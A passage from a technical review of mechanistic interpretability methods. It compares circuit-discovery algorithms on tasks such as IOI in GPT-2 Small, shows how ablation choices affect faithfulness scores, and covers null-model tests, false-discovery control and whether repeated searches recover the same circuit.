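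Later in 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran an open competition on the benchmark, and three teams entered eight methods (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team averaged the scores from three EAP variants and Edge Pruning. It started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG's scores to save time. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the averaged scores gave a CPR of 2.43, compared with just under 1.9 for EAP-IG. Another team resampled the data and dropped edges whose effect changed sign across samples. Its CMD scores matched the best earlier ones on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it scored 0.45, far worse than EAP-IG's 0.14.

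The competition produced circuits that behave more like the model or do the task better. But the column for the known circuit is blank for every entry, so there is no evidence on whether the new methods report fewer false edges.

### Six algorithms on one task

CircuitKIT lets researchers compare both kinds of measure. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) used it in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* to run six algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 Small. Three of these have not yet come up in this report. EAP-GP is a version of EAP-IG that adapts the path between the two prompts to the model. IBCircuit learns a mask over components. CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows the relevant part through the model.

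The patching score measures how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is set to its corrupted value, and the ablation score measures the same thing with everything outside set to zero. To compare the algorithms with the hand analysis, Seth and colleagues counted how many of each algorithm's 15 top-ranked components were among 15 reference heads.

| Algorithm | Patching score | Ablation score | Reference heads found | Share found | Time in seconds |
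|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 of 15 | 0.600 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 of 15 | 0.600 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 of 15 | 0.667 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 of 15 | 0.133 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 of 15 | 0.333 | 63 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 of 15 | 0.000 | 25 |

Each algorithm picked 15 components and the reference contains 15 heads, so precision and recall are equal. EAP's precision is 60%. Its six wrong picks come from the 141 components outside the reference, a false-positive rate of only 4%. Fifteen random picks would find one or two of the heads on average, so ACDC did hardly better than chance. Random picks would miss all 15 heads about a fifth of the time.

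CD-T has a perfect ablation score but found none of the reference heads. The overlap column counts only the top 15 components, while the ablation score is for the whole circuit. At the setting Seth and colleagues used, a circuit appears to keep about 70% of all components, or around 109 of GPT-2 Small's 156, so it could include many of the reference heads. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that CD-T's top 15 can do the task.

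The reference also puts CD-T at a disadvantage. It contains only heads, so all 12 of the model's MLPs, which CD-T picked, count as wrong. One of them is the first MLP, which nearly always changes the answer when its output is replaced. Each of the EAP methods picked it too. The reference also leaves out 11 of the 26 heads listed in the hand analysis of IOI, so picking any of those would count as an error. The true precision of most of these methods is probably higher than the table suggests, though nobody can say by how much. But CD-T's three remaining picks were all heads outside the reference, while EAP found nine heads inside it.

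ACDC's low score also calls for caution. Seth and colleagues had to convert its edges, whose number depends on the threshold, into a fixed number of components, and they blame the score on that conversion rather than the search. That seems plausible, since the selected components include every head in layer 10. ACDC did much better on the greater-than task and tied for first on InterpBench. All the results in the table also come from a single run.

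### From small models to large ones

Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case test because, they argue, a method that can't find the right circuit in these tiny models won't find it in a state-of-the-art one. That argument is doubtful for gradient-based methods, because the InterpBench models have unusually small gradients, which might cause a method to fail even if it works well on ordinary models. Success on InterpBench is even weaker evidence about large models, because each InterpBench model does only one task, whereas a language model uses the same heads and MLPs for many tasks, and a search has to separate one from the rest.

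Results on MIB don't always carry over from one language model to another, even on the same task. On IOI, exact patching has a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 Small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a model only a few times larger. A competition entry that scores whole paths through the network went from 0.02 to 0.57 between the same two models. EAP-IG is much more consistent on IOI, with a CMD of 0.04 or less in all four models. But on the harder science questions, its two versions got 0.22 and 0.37 in Llama, and plain EAP did better than both with 0.18. Task difficulty seems to matter at least as much as model size.

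Makou and colleagues found a sharper reversal in Pythia, a family of open language models. They gave EAP-IG's circuits the same number of edges as ACDC's. In models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits kept 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79–99%. They note that taking the top-ranked edges can leave disconnected pieces, a problem Hanna and colleagues had also found in GPT-2 Small. This result is hard to reconcile with EAP-IG's first place on MIB. It could be partly because CMD gives so little weight to small circuits, where missing connections do the most damage. Makou and colleagues also used different tasks and measures from MIB, so the results can't be compared directly.

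CircuitKIT's results on other models have a similar gap. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on IOI and greater-than in models from six families, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The patching scores were all above 0.9, while the ablation scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. They did not check the circuits against a reference, since the detailed hand analysis of IOI was done on GPT-2 Small.

Bhaskar and colleagues had the same difficulty on a larger scale with CodeLlama-13B. Edge Pruning found two circuits for evaluating logical expressions, one for prompts with instructions and one for prompts with examples. Each had about 0.04% of the model's edges and matched its accuracy. The larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and they concluded that the model uses largely the same mechanism in both cases. They had no reference circuit, so they could not calculate what share of those edges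 were false positives, and their evidence that the circuits are right is that the circuits perform as well as the model.

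## Does a high faithfulness score mean the right circuit was found?

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness when they have no reference circuit to compare it with. But in CircuitKIT, CD-T got a perfect ablation score even though none of its top-ranked components were reference heads, which is a reason to be cautious about high scores. The strength of a score as evidence depends on how researchers calculate it and what they substitute for the removed components.

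### Calculating the score

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by KL divergence or logit difference. KL divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

KL = Σₜ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the full model's probability for token t, and q(t) is the circuit's. Logit difference compares the logits of only two answers, such as "Mary" and "John" in IOI. The score is then the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's.

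Logit difference and KL divergence can disagree badly. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 50% and "John" 1.4%, while the circuit gives them 5% and 0.14%. The ratio between the two probabilities is the same, so the logit difference is too, and the circuit scores 100% on that measure. But the circuit puts about 95% of its probability on other words, compared with 49% for the model. The KL divergence is about 0.86, even if those other words keep their relative proportions.

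The order of averaging also affects the score. Suppose the model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's gap is 2 on both. Averaging the gaps first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first. When Miller and colleagues averaged the per-prompt percentages instead, the same IOI circuit got a much higher score.

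### What each ablation tests

Under zero ablation, a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) needs the parts that make the model output a name at all. Mean ablation and resampling, which inserts values from another prompt, preserve the information that the answer is a name, so they test only whether the circuit can choose the right one. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task, so the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation.

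Researchers who use mean ablation also have to choose which prompts to average over. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated. A circuit could then score well without the heads that detect the repetition. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging over sentences with three different names.

Resampling can lower accuracy more than mean ablation because it inserts evidence for a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues retested a task in which Pythia 2.8B has to name which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing, while resampling gave 0% because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. The published circuit also scored 0% under resampling. The original analysis aimed only to find where the model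 recalls the fact, so this score doesn't refute it.

Their retest of the IOI circuit raised more serious doubts. The published score of 87% came from mean ablation of whole heads at specified word positions. When they ablated edges instead, which matches the original hypothesis more closely, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when they used resampling instead of mean ablation, or ablated at every word position instead of only the specified ones, and some combinations gave scores below zero. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

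Matching the ablation to the reference circuit can fix part of this problem. When Miller and colleagues revised the reference circuits for the two Tracr programs to suit ablation by resampling, ACDC and two older methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues didn't rely on faithfulness alone. They added two criteria, completeness (the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task) and minimality (it contains nothing irrelevant). Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model, C the circuit and K any set of components in C. The circuit is complete if, for every K,

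|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| is small,

where C ∖ K means the circuit without K. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage. A circuit that left out one input of an OR gate would fail this test.

The circuit is minimal if, for every component v in it, there is some K for which

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large.

Removing K first lets backup components count as necessary.

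Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that lacked the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. The simpler circuit was slightly more faithful. Its logit gap was within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46. They then removed the same heads from each circuit and from the full model to see whether the results still matched. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, while the larger one seemed fine. But when they chose heads one at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, it reached 3.09 for the larger circuit and was similarly large for the simpler one. Testing every subset of 26 heads would take about 67 million comparisons, so in practice nobody can confirm that a circuit this size is complete.

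*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a less demanding version of completeness that tests only the case K = C. It removes the whole circuit and checks that performance falls to the level of a fully ablated model. This test can reveal a second route outside the circuit, but not the kind of partial damage that Wang and colleagues found with their search.

Passing all three tests doesn't guarantee that every part of a circuit is needed. Niels and Iván constructed a simple counterexample. Component A does the task perfectly, two other components always output −1 and +1, and the model adds all three outputs together. The constants cancel out, so the full model scores 1, as A would alone. But if zero ablation removes only one constant, the sum is wrong and the score falls to 0.

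If the circuit is the whole model, it is faithful and complete because it is identical to the model, and minimal because removing any single component reduces the score to 0. But A alone also scores 1 and passes all three tests. The minimality test doesn't show that the two constants are unnecessary because it removes components one at a time, and the constants can only be removed together without lowering the score. If they were treated as a single component, the test would correctly show that it is unnecessary. The result therefore depends on how finely researchers divide the model.

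This example relies on zero ablation. Mean ablation or resampling would leave both constants unchanged, so the test would reject them. But the completeness test has a related flaw that can mislead someone trying to improve a circuit. The circuit made up of A and +1 fails it even though nothing useful is missing, and the fix is to remove +1. Shi and colleagues later developed statistical tests of similar criteria.

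### Inputs on which the circuit fails

A circuit with a high average faithfulness score can still fail badly on some inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. For each task, they combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, ran the circuit with resampling on all one million pairs, and measured the KL divergence between its output and the full model's.

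| Circuit | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI pair used the sentence "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model strongly favoured "Tiffany", while the circuit's top answer was "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that romantic objects were common among the failures and suggested that parts outside the circuit become active in such contexts. Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, but the other four involve a basketball. In all ten, a man gives something to a woman and the replacement sentence contains only men's names, so gender could be at least part of the explanation.

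The greater-than circuit did much better. Its top answer matched the model's even on its ten worst pairs. Those pairs combine a late start year, such as 1694, with a replacement year ending in 01, so a large divergence on them is unsurprising.

The test was harsher than the original evaluations because any clean prompt could be paired with any corrupted one. For IOI, the replacement sentence could differ in place and object as well as names. With the original, more closely matched pairs, the averages improved, but the worst IOI pair was still more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. Random sampling also can't establish the true worst case. By the paper's calculation, 1,736 independent samples are enough to put an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 99% confidence, but rarer failures could be worse.

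### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

A flawed score could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. Replacing the values outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, a problem they call context distortion. A circuit might therefore score well because it is robust to the replacements, not because it works as the intact model does.

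They compared circuits of equal size, so that none could win by keeping more of the model. Each circuit got two scores:

- Faithfulness, F, is the negative KL divergence on 100 validation prompts, under resampling, mean ablation or zero ablation.
- Behaviour, Q, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model on 100 new prompts, always under resampling. For greater-than, Q counts valid years instead of matching answers.

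A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the higher Q has the lower F. Misranking was measured on four tasks (IOI, greater-than, Python documentation and acronym completion) and on ten InterpBench models.

Their first experiment used no search algorithm. They took each reference circuit, replaced between one component and 75% of the components with random ones from outside it, and compared the resulting circuits with each other. In the second, they ran four search methods 30 times per task and compared each method's circuits. One of the four, Edge-SP, learns a mask over edges, much like Edge Pruning. The table gives the percentage of circuit pairs misranked under each ablation. For the search methods, it combines the four tasks in ordinary language models.

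| Circuits compared | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited IOI circuits | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Edited greater-than circuits | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Edited Python documentation circuits | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Edited acronym circuits | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |
| Found by EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

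On the greater-than task, choosing between edited circuits by their zero-ablation score was less accurate than chance. When the score picked the wrong circuit, that circuit's Q was on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the other's. Other measures were only slightly better than KL under resampling. Logit difference misranked 16.4% of the pairs from search methods and a similar measure based on probabilities misranked 17.6%, compared with 18.0% for KL. All three measures sometimes agreed on the wrong circuit.

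To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues picked 100 pairs from the search methods' output that KL misranked on both the validation prompts and the new ones, and whose circuits differed in Q by at least half a point. They then restored some of the values outside the circuits to what they would have been in the intact model, and checked whether the better circuit now got the higher score. For each pair, they tried ten random selections of the eligible groups of connections at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. For 96 of the pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60, restoring 5% of the groups, typically the connections into a single component, was enough.

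### How much the misrankings prove

Q is also measured on an ablated model, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can reproduce the model's answers under resampling without using the model's mechanism. A higher Q therefore doesn't prove that a circuit is the right one. Q also gives resampling an advantage over the other ablations. The 53.4% for greater-than shows that zero ablation and resampling often disagree about which circuit is better, but this alone doesn't show that resampling is right.

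Some independent evidence supports Q. The published IOI circuit scores 99%, while versions of it with 20% of the edges replaced average 66%. All ten InterpBench reference circuits score above 97%. But the published circuit for Python documentation scores only 34%, and three of the four search methods found circuits that scored higher on average. Unless that published circuit is badly wrong, Q is a weak guide to the true mechanism on this task.

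The best evidence against zero ablation comes from an InterpBench model, where the intended circuit is known. Geng and colleagues made 30 circuits by randomly replacing 83 of the known circuit's 111 edges. These circuits matched the model's answer only about 11% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the known circuit. Yet all 30 got a higher faithfulness score than the known circuit under zero ablation, and none did under resampling. The known circuit may rely on constant outputs from components outside it, which zero ablation removes. This is also the likely reason for a similar result that Gupta and colleagues got on another InterpBench model.

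The misranking rates for search methods under resampling are less worrying than they look, because most of the misranked pairs differed only slightly in Q, by a median of 0.67 percentage points. Each circuit answers 100 prompts with three different replacements, so on most of these tasks that difference amounts to two answers out of 300. Another hundred prompts could easily reverse the order. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by five points or more, and those 36 are 0.7% of all the pairs compared. The rates are probably higher than for edited circuits because circuits from one search method tend to be so alike. EAP-IG's greater-than circuits, for example, averaged 99.7%, which leaves little difference to rank them by.

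Context distortion also can't fully explain the misrankings under resampling, since F and Q are then both measured on circuits with resampled surroundings. They use different prompts and measure different things. KL is sensitive to any change in probability, while Q changes only when the top answer does. The two could therefore disagree even if ablation caused no distortion.

The restoration test shows that the surroundings influence the ranking, but its result of 96 out of 100 overstates how well distortion explains the errors. Each pair had up to 50 chances to succeed, and the larger restorations put back most of what the ablation had removed. The test also had no control group. Geng and colleagues could repeat the procedure on pairs that the score had ranked correctly. If it reversed those rankings just as often, the test would only show that rankings are fragile.

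### What a high score can establish

A high score under resampling is evidence of sufficiency because it shows that, on the tested prompts, the circuit can carry enough of the information that distinguishes clean prompts from corrupted ones to reproduce the model's output. A low score shows that something outside the circuit matters under that ablation. The score can also separate good circuits from clearly bad ones. Among edited circuits for the four language-model tasks, resampling gave the higher score to a circuit that was worse by at least five points of Q in only 333 of 50,535 pairs.

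A high faithfulness score can't show that the circuit is the only one that could reproduce the model's output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes small networks trained to compute XOR in which many different circuits reproduced the output perfectly, and each circuit had several valid interpretations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The argument is that a large model has so many possible subsets of edges that some very different ones will add up to nearly the same output. If the model scores its top answer well above the others, these small differences in output don't change the prediction.

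That is an existence proof, so it doesn't show how often alternatives occur in practice. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured this on a small scale by testing every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

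## How many findings would turn up by chance?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

Faithfulness scores have a similar problem, because a score means little without knowing how high it would be if there were no circuit to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which interpretability methods return plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

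### Findings in random networks

The paper's example uses BERT, an older language model, with its weights randomised. Several of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove those correlations. But a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) also predicted the sentiment better than guessing, which is not just luck. A random network still turns each word into its own consistent pattern of numbers, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "awful" goes with bad reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

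Methods that intervene on a network can fail in the same way. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm and learn a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then swap a variable's value between two prompts and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports 100% accuracy on this test for IOI in randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task. It also proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a flexible enough map can match any network to any algorithm. The proof does not apply to linear maps, which most researchers use.

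For sparse autoencoders, the main evidence comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on the activations. A language model then labelled 100 features per autoencoder and used each label to judge which words in a text activate the feature. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest.

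Many of the labels for random networks could well be correct. Features in these networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while features in later layers of the trained models were less tied to particular words. A label such as "the word 'bank'" can be accurate and still describe something that training did not produce. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both how well the labels fit and how abstract the features are.

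Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Their baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's knowledge, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. One of these baselines is only partly random, because training can move each feature's direction as long as it keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a feature can stay within that limit and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction the autoencoder has learned.

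The experiment on artificial data is harder to dismiss because the researchers built the activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and could count how many each autoencoder recovered. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

### Comparing a result with null models

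*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test that works for any method with a numerical score:

1. Run the method on the real network and record the score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Make B null models, for example by randomising the network's weights, and run the same method on each.
3. Count the null models that score at least as high as the real network, and calculate

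p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high) / (B + 1)

With B = 99 null models, a result that beats them all has p = 1/100 = 0.01. If four null models match or beat it, p = 5/100 = 0.05, and if 30 do, p = 0.31. The extra 1 counts the real network. If the real network were no different from the null models, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come first 1% of the time. The test is valid for any B, but a small B limits how low p can go. With 20 null models, the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048.

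The paper applies the test to probes, using 100 null models. Probes on every layer of the real BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on random networks. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers.

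### What the randomisation decides

A null model removes some of the network's structure and keeps the rest, so the test can only detect what the removed structure contributed. Randomising all the weights tests whether training contributed anything. Keeping the word embeddings and randomising the later layers tests whether those layers add to what the embeddings contain. Reinitialising one block tests what that block contributes, and using a partly trained checkpoint tests what the rest of training added.

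A probe for the latitude and longitude of places in Pythia-160M shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location (an R² of 0.45), and this fell to about 38% after they passed through random layers. The trained network's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, but most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings, and anyone comparing the probe only with guessing would have attributed all of it to the layers.

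*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), which studies models trained on gene data, calls the choice of null "one of the most consequential decisions" in the work. Its weakest null shuffles feature values across genes. A stricter one shuffles the labels for which genes regulate each other, but only among gene pairs with similar correlation and connectivity. A finding that beats the first null but not the second may reflect only how correlated and well connected the genes are.

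### Testing thousands of candidates

A pipeline that tests every feature can produce many false positives even if each test is valid. If an autoencoder has 32,768 features and none is related to a behaviour, about 1,638 will pass at p < 0.05.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but the threshold for 32,768 features becomes about 0.0000015. With 99 null models, p can't go below 0.01, so no feature could pass. For any feature to pass, the test would need at least 655,359 null models.

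A few errors in a list of candidates are usually tolerable if most of the list is right. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported items that are false. Controlling it directly limits precision errors, but a low false-positive rate does not when true items are as rare as the edges in the greater-than circuit.

The standard procedure, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. To control the false discovery rate at q, it finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, then accepts the first k features. Suppose 100 of 1,000 features have p-values of 0.01 or less. Chance alone would produce at most about 10 of these, or 10% of the list, so the procedure accepts all 100 at q = 0.1. If only 20 features had such low p-values, chance could account for half of them, and the procedure would use a lower cut-off.

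### Knockoffs for autoencoder features

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee doesn't cover every kind of dependence between tests, and features often activate together. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used a method designed for correlated variables, which gives each feature a knockoff. This is an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but contains no extra information about the answer.

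Enkhbayar took 4,096 film reviews labelled positive or negative and recorded the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia-70M. A classifier then learned to predict the labels from the features and their knockoffs together. Each feature's score W is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to chance. The procedure picks the smallest threshold t for which

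(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, since a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 0.1.

The guarantee requires knowing the exact joint distribution of the features, which Enkhbayar approximated with a Gaussian (a multidimensional bell curve). A Gaussian fits autoencoder features badly because they are never negative and often zero. One of the top-ranked features was active on only 5% of the reviews. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) shows that errors in the assumed distribution raise the false discovery rate in proportion to their size. Enkhbayar did not measure these errors, so the true rate could be well above 10%.

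Enkhbayar also writes that "at most 10%" of the 129 discoveries are false, but the method limits the average proportion of false discoveries over repeated experiments, and the proportion in any one list can be higher. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 383 features are noise, but that doesn't follow, because the procedure limits false positives and may miss real features whose effects are too weak to detect. The test didn't include the other 32,256 features in the autoencoder.

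Even a perfect knockoff test would show only that a feature helps to predict the reviews' labels, not that Pythia uses the feature or that training produced it. A probe can read sentiment from a random BERT, so a knockoff test on a random network could probably produce statistically sound "discoveries" too. Ruling this out also requires a null model.

### Testing published circuits

Random networks are less useful as null models for circuits because they can't do IOI, so there is no behaviour for a circuit to reproduce. Shi and colleagues compared circuits with the full model and with random circuits inside the same trained model. They tested the two Tracr programs and four circuits that people had found by hand, including an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it predicts "ley").

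They began with three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge matters more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit. They used a Bonferroni correction here because they tested every edge.

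| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Failing one of the three tests is more informative than passing it. The null hypothesis in each is that the circuit is good, so a circuit can pass because the test was too weak. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens, but the Python documentation circuit passed the minimality test even though they could remove a few of its edges without affecting its performance.

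Two looser tests compare a circuit with random ones. In the first, the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This test is easy to pass, because losing a few important edges can ruin the behaviour. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of being included, a random circuit would contain a given set of 100 edges only about once in 38,000 tries. The second test uses random circuits of the same size as the one being tested, which Shi and colleagues point out would be even easier to beat. Passing either test shows that a circuit is better than edges picked at random, but not how many of its edges are wrong.

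The other test checks whether removing a circuit does more damage than removing a random one of the same size. Removing the IOI circuit did, as expected. But under resampling, it also did more damage than replacing the values on *every* edge in the model. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage alone is not a reliable measure of a circuit's quality.

### Looking at the results as they come in

Researchers often check a score after 100 prompts, then after 500, and stop once it looks good enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if they choose the number of prompts in advance, because each extra check gives them another chance to stop on a score that is high by chance.

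*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true average. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% error among the looks at the data, giving look n a share proportional to 1/n². These shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the experiment runs. The intervals are wider as a result. For a score between 0 and 1 and 2,000 samples, the margin is about ±0.07, compared with ±0.03 for the same kind of bound with a sample size fixed in advance.

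A second version gets much narrower intervals by treating the test as a series of bets. To test whether the true average could be 0.90, for example, an imaginary gambler bets against it. If the average is 0.90, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. If the stake grows that much, the test rules out 0.90. The stake can grow quickly when scores vary little. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, this version reduced the margin to about ±0.005.

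Asiaee tested five IOI circuits with between 3 and 13 heads by restoring their clean activations in a run on the corrupted prompt. The circuits recovered 96–97% of the logit gap on average. The betting method needed 102 to 118 samples to establish that a circuit recovered at least 90% of the gap. The simpler method needed 1,875 samples for the 13-head circuit.

Researchers can also focus on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they give those results less weight in the average. If they compare many circuits and report the best, they still need to correct for multiple tests. With 500 simulated runs per setting, the betting intervals contained the true value in 93–100% of runs. Asiaee describes this as meeting the nominal level, but 93% would fall slightly short of the 95% used for the IOI results.

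The guarantee covers only the chosen score on the chosen kind of intervention. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, Asiaee kept half the units in one layer of a small network and swapped some of their values between images. The reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%.

### Several explanations can beat the same null

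All five IOI circuits passed the 90% test, including one with just three name mover heads. Those three heads score well because their clean activations already contain the results of the heads that detect the repeated name. Their score is precise and far above chance, but it is not evidence that the three heads are the whole mechanism.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses an OR gate to show that beating a null model doesn't identify a unique circuit. Either input is enough to reproduce the output, so three circuits (one with each input and one with both) will beat a null model that can't do the task. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves two, because the inputs are interchangeable. More samples don't help either, because all three circuits have the same true score.

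Switching on each input separately, as Chen and colleagues did with denoising, identifies the circuit that contains both. But this works because the researcher already knows which two parts to test. In a large network, backups may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that expose them is an unsolved problem.

A trivial finding can also beat a null model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) found that ranking autoencoder features by how often they were active inflated the results of one acceptance test. All the "most interpretable" features selected this way responded most strongly to the word "the".

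## Would the same pipeline find the same circuit again?

Repeating a search may produce a different circuit, even if the first circuit clearly beat a null model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue that a circuit is a statistical estimate and that researchers should report how much it varies, as they would for any other estimate.

The Jaccard index measures how much two circuits overlap. It is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

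J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edges in common. If two 100-edge circuits share 72 edges, they have 128 distinct edges between them, so the index is 72/128, or about 0.56. If they share 50, it is about 0.33.

### Repeating the search on new samples

Méloux and colleagues first measured the exact causal effect of each edge in GPT-2 Small on every IOI prompt. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half the mean. EAP's gradient-based estimates varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

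A search averages each edge's score over many prompts, which reduces the effect of variation between prompts. If the standard deviation across prompts is as large as the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of a tenth of the mean. But the search ranks thousands of edges, so small errors can still change which edges near the cut-off are included in the circuit.

To see the effect on whole circuits, they ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap datasets, each made by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement, and the models were GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuit error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

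| Task | Model | Average overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| IOI | Llama | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| IOI | Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Greater-than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Greater-than | Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 |
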